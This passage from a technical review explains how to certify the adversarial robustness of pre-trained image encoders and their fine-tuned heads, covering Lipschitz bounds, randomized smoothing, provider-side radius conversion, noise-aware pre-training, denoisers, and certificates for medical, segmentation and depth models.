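The second term is needed because the local constant applies only to images within a distance of γ. If the constant is 4 within a distance of 0.5, then 1.5/4 = 0.375 is a valid radius because it falls within that distance. If the constant is 3 within a distance of 0.3, then 1.5/3 = 0.5, but the proof holds only up to 0.3, so the radius is 0.3.

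Zhong and Tandon bound the first few layers of a network in this way and apply randomized smoothing to the rest. At a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, they certified 43.2% of images, compared with 22.0% for the original smoothing method and 39.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. But they trained each network for this purpose and often bounded only its first layer, whereas a team that downloads a large encoder would have to bound all of it.

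### REaaS: the provider converts the radius

A hospital that uses an encoder through a paid online service can't calculate these bounds, because it never sees the weights. It could still use randomized smoothing, but it would have to send the provider up to 100,000 noisy copies of every X-ray. Qu and colleagues propose that the provider offer a second service, which converts a radius in the features into a radius in the image:

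1. The hospital sends an X-ray and receives its features.
2. It certifies its own head on those features, by smoothing or any other method, and obtains a feature radius.
3. It sends the X-ray and the feature radius to the provider, which returns the certified radius for the image.

In the third step, the provider tries an image radius and calculates a guaranteed upper limit on how far the features could move. If the limit is below the feature radius, the provider tries a larger image radius, and otherwise a smaller one. It calculates the limit with CROWN, a method that carries upper and lower bounds for a given image through the network layer by layer. The hospital sends two queries for each X-ray. In tests on CIFAR-10, the provider's computing time per image fell from 74 seconds to 1 second.

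An ordinary encoder still gives very small radii, so Qu and colleagues also changed the pre-training. They added the product of the layer constants to the loss of MoCo, a contrastive method, to keep the product low during training. The table gives average certified radii for encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Pre-training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
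|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with the added penalty | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |

Nguyen and colleagues found RoCL fairly robust under PGD attacks, but its certified radii are hardly larger than those of ordinary MoCo. The low values show that CROWN can't prove much about an encoder that wasn't trained for provable bounds, and they aren't evidence that RoCL is fragile.

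The penalty's gains are large in relative terms but small in practice. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, so the best radius in the table, 0.275, covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 1.3/255. Larger images can make the radii look better than they are. When the hospital's picture is bigger than the encoder's input, the provider shrinks it, which also shrinks the perturbation. With CIFAR-10 pictures at 16, 32 and 64 pixels, CROWN alone gave average radii of 0.082, 0.138 and 0.303, but all three cover ℓ∞ perturbations of up to only 0.6/255 to 0.8/255.

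A weaker guarantee may be easier to give. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attacker limited to small changes can't push an image far past the decision boundary, so a successful adversarial example has a small margin. In tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack, and 62% to 82% of those rejections came with a proof.

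The detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%. With a vision transformer and a budget of 0.1, the share was only 3.6%.

### Encoders that have never seen noise

Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 adds noise that typically changes a pixel value by about 64 of the 255 levels. An encoder trained on clean images may give nearly useless features for images this noisy, and then the vote over the noisy copies has no clear winner.

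*Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding noise during pre-training solves this. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then adapted to CIFAR-10. In the table, "noisy" means noise with σ = 0.25, and "mixed" means clean images together with images at several noise levels.

| Pre-training | Adaptation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
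|---|---|---|---|
| clean | head only, clean | 94.3% | 10.1% |
| clean | head only, noisy | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| clean | whole network, noisy | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| noisy | head only, clean | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| noisy | whole network, clean | 94.4% | 21.6% |
| mixed | head only, clean | 96.0% | 67.3% |
| mixed | whole network, clean | 98.0% | 71.4% |

When an encoder was pre-trained only on clean images and then frozen, certified accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Training the head on noisy images barely helped, so the features mostly lacked the useful information. Pre-training the encoder on noisy images fixed this, but fine-tuning the whole model on clean images then removed most of the benefit, as it often does for robustness to attacks.

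Encoders pre-trained on a mix of clean and noisy pictures kept much more of their robustness after full fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues explain that these encoders have already learned to handle both kinds together, so clean fine-tuning requires only small changes. They also had to replace batch normalisation, because it uses averages over clean and noisy pictures in pre-training but over only clean ones in fine-tuning, and the clean averages don't suit the noisy copies needed for the certificate.

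In the paper's main comparison, which uses the best of three noise levels for each radius, the mixed model's certified accuracy is 80.1% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 1, it is behind, with 31.6% against 39.8%. The paper describes the model as having 98.0% clean accuracy and 80.1% certified accuracy simultaneously, but the two figures come from different ways of running it. The model reaches 98.0% when it classifies each clean picture once, which gives no guarantee. The smoothed version, which has the guarantee, classifies 90.2% of clean pictures correctly.

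A large encoder pre-trained without noise can also help if the team fine-tunes all of it on noisy images. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) reports this for CLIP, fine-tuned on the 5,000 training images of STL-10. The average certified radius of correctly classified images was 1.48, compared with 0.63 for a smaller network trained from scratch, and both models had 61% clean accuracy. Training only a head on CLIP gave much worse results. The noise still lowered accuracy, since CLIP with a linear head reached 97.9% on STL-10 in the same paper with a defence against poisoned training data that doesn't add noise.

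### Denoising and medical models

A team that can't retrain the encoder can put a denoiser in front of it to try to restore each noisy copy of the input. The proof still holds because it applies to any network, and the denoiser counts as part of the network. In a table by Qiu and colleagues, a denoising method from 2020 certifies 56% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 61% for the original form of smoothing, which trains the whole classifier on noisy images.

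Xia and colleagues combined a small denoiser with a *mapper*, a module that corrects the features afterwards. With σ = 0.5, these raised the average radius within which the features keep a similarity of 0.5:

| Encoder | Without the modules | With the modules |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

In classification with CLIP, the denoiser increased the average certified radius more than the mapper did. The radius was 0.34 with neither module, 0.62 with the mapper alone, 0.73 with the denoiser alone and 0.82 with both. The tests did not include DINOv2 or DINOv3.

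The encoders stayed frozen, but the modules were trained on images from the same 50 ImageNet classes used in the test. A denoiser trained on everyday photographs may remove the wrong details from an X-ray or add false ones. The hospital could train its own denoiser, although Qu and colleagues point out that this is hard for a client with little data.

PromptSmooth (Hussein et al., 2024) adapts medical vision-language models to noise by learning *prompts*, small additions to the text input. This takes much less training than changing the encoder. Learned text can move the class vectors to suit noisy images, but it can't recover information that the image encoder has lost. Qiu and colleagues got poor results with a noise-trained head on a clean encoder, which suggests that this limit could matter, though their encoder was much smaller and hadn't been trained on medical images.

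Noise is a particular problem when the finding is faint. Suppose a shadow on a greyscale X-ray is 10 levels darker than its surroundings and covers 100 pixels. With σ = 0.25, the average noise over that area has a standard deviation of 6.4 levels, so the shadow stands out by only about 1.6 standard deviations. Even a perfect reader would often miss it or see one that isn't there. At σ = 0.5, the shadow would stand out by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

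### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Every certificate described so far applies to particular weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the earlier proof no longer applies, even if the new model is just as robust. Freezing the encoder avoids this problem because the bound on the encoder still holds and only the margins change.

If the weights change only a little, the team can sometimes update the proof. With LoRA, a layer's new Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the constants of the original matrix W₀ and the added product BA. Suppose this raises the bound for each of ten layers from 2 to 2.1. The product of the bounds rises from 1,024 to about 1,670, so the certified radius falls by nearly 40%. This update takes little compute, but the original bound was already too loose to be useful.

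A better starting bound requires comparing the old and new encoders. Suppose their features differ by at most 0.2 on every image within the radius. In the earlier example, with a margin of 1.5 and a constant of 10, the new encoder's radius is then at least (1.5 − 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.11. The 0.2 limit must hold on attacked images too, and comparing the encoders on clean images can't establish that.

Smoothing certificates are easier to update when the task stays the same. Suppose a compressed model disagrees with the original on at most 2% of the noisy copies of an image. If the original gave the top class a probability of 90% and the runner-up 10%, these become 88% and 12% at worst, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59. Updating the certificate requires estimating only the disagreement rate, and a rate near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than a probability near 90%.

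Votes from the old task can't be reused for a new one, because there is no way to match votes for "dog" or "truck" with votes for "pneumonia". A team can reuse the encoder's output instead. If the encoder is frozen, the features of an input's noisy copies are the same for every head, so the team can store them and recount the votes whenever it changes the classes. This also suits zero-shot classification with CLIP. Xia and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Nirala and co-authors that uses caching and incremental smoothing for CLIP-style classifiers.

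A certifiably robust network can also be used to speed up the training of another. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) train a new network to copy a certifiably robust one's outputs on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, this was about eight times faster than SmoothMix, a leading training method for smoothing, and the results were at least as good. With one architecture, the average certified radius was 0.564, compared with 0.538 for SmoothMix. However, both networks do the same task, and the new one needs its own certificate.

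### Segmentation and depth

For a road-scene model, smoothing needs a separate vote for every pixel, and a Cityscapes picture has about 2.1 million pixels. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 2,100 of them could be wrong in one picture. A simple correction that gives 99.9% confidence in all of them together allows each pixel an error rate of one in 2.1 billion. With 100 noisy copies that all agree and σ = 0.5, this correction reduces the certified radius for a pixel from 0.75 to 0.43. Pixels at the edge of an object, which may make up most of a distant pedestrian, are even harder to certify because the noisy copies often disagree there.

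Depth estimation produces a number rather than a class, so a certificate can only limit how much that number changes. Cohen and colleagues mention a general result that makes this possible. If a model's output always lies between 0 and 1, and h is its average over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then a perturbation δ can change Φ⁻¹(h) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF.

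Suppose a model estimates distances between 0 and 10 metres, and its average estimate for a pedestrian is 5 metres, so h is 0.5. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, the result guarantees only that the estimate stays between 3.1 and 6.9 metres. An attacker could make a perturbation of that length on a 224 by 224 colour image by changing each colour value by less than a fifth of a brightness level.

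Xia and colleagues suggest that their feature certificate could extend to such tasks by treating the whole output as one long vector and certifying its cosine similarity to the clean output. They did not test this, and the similarity can stay high despite the errors that matter most. If a pedestrian covers 1% of a street scene and the model relabels every one of those pixels as road, the similarity between the old and new label maps is still 0.99.
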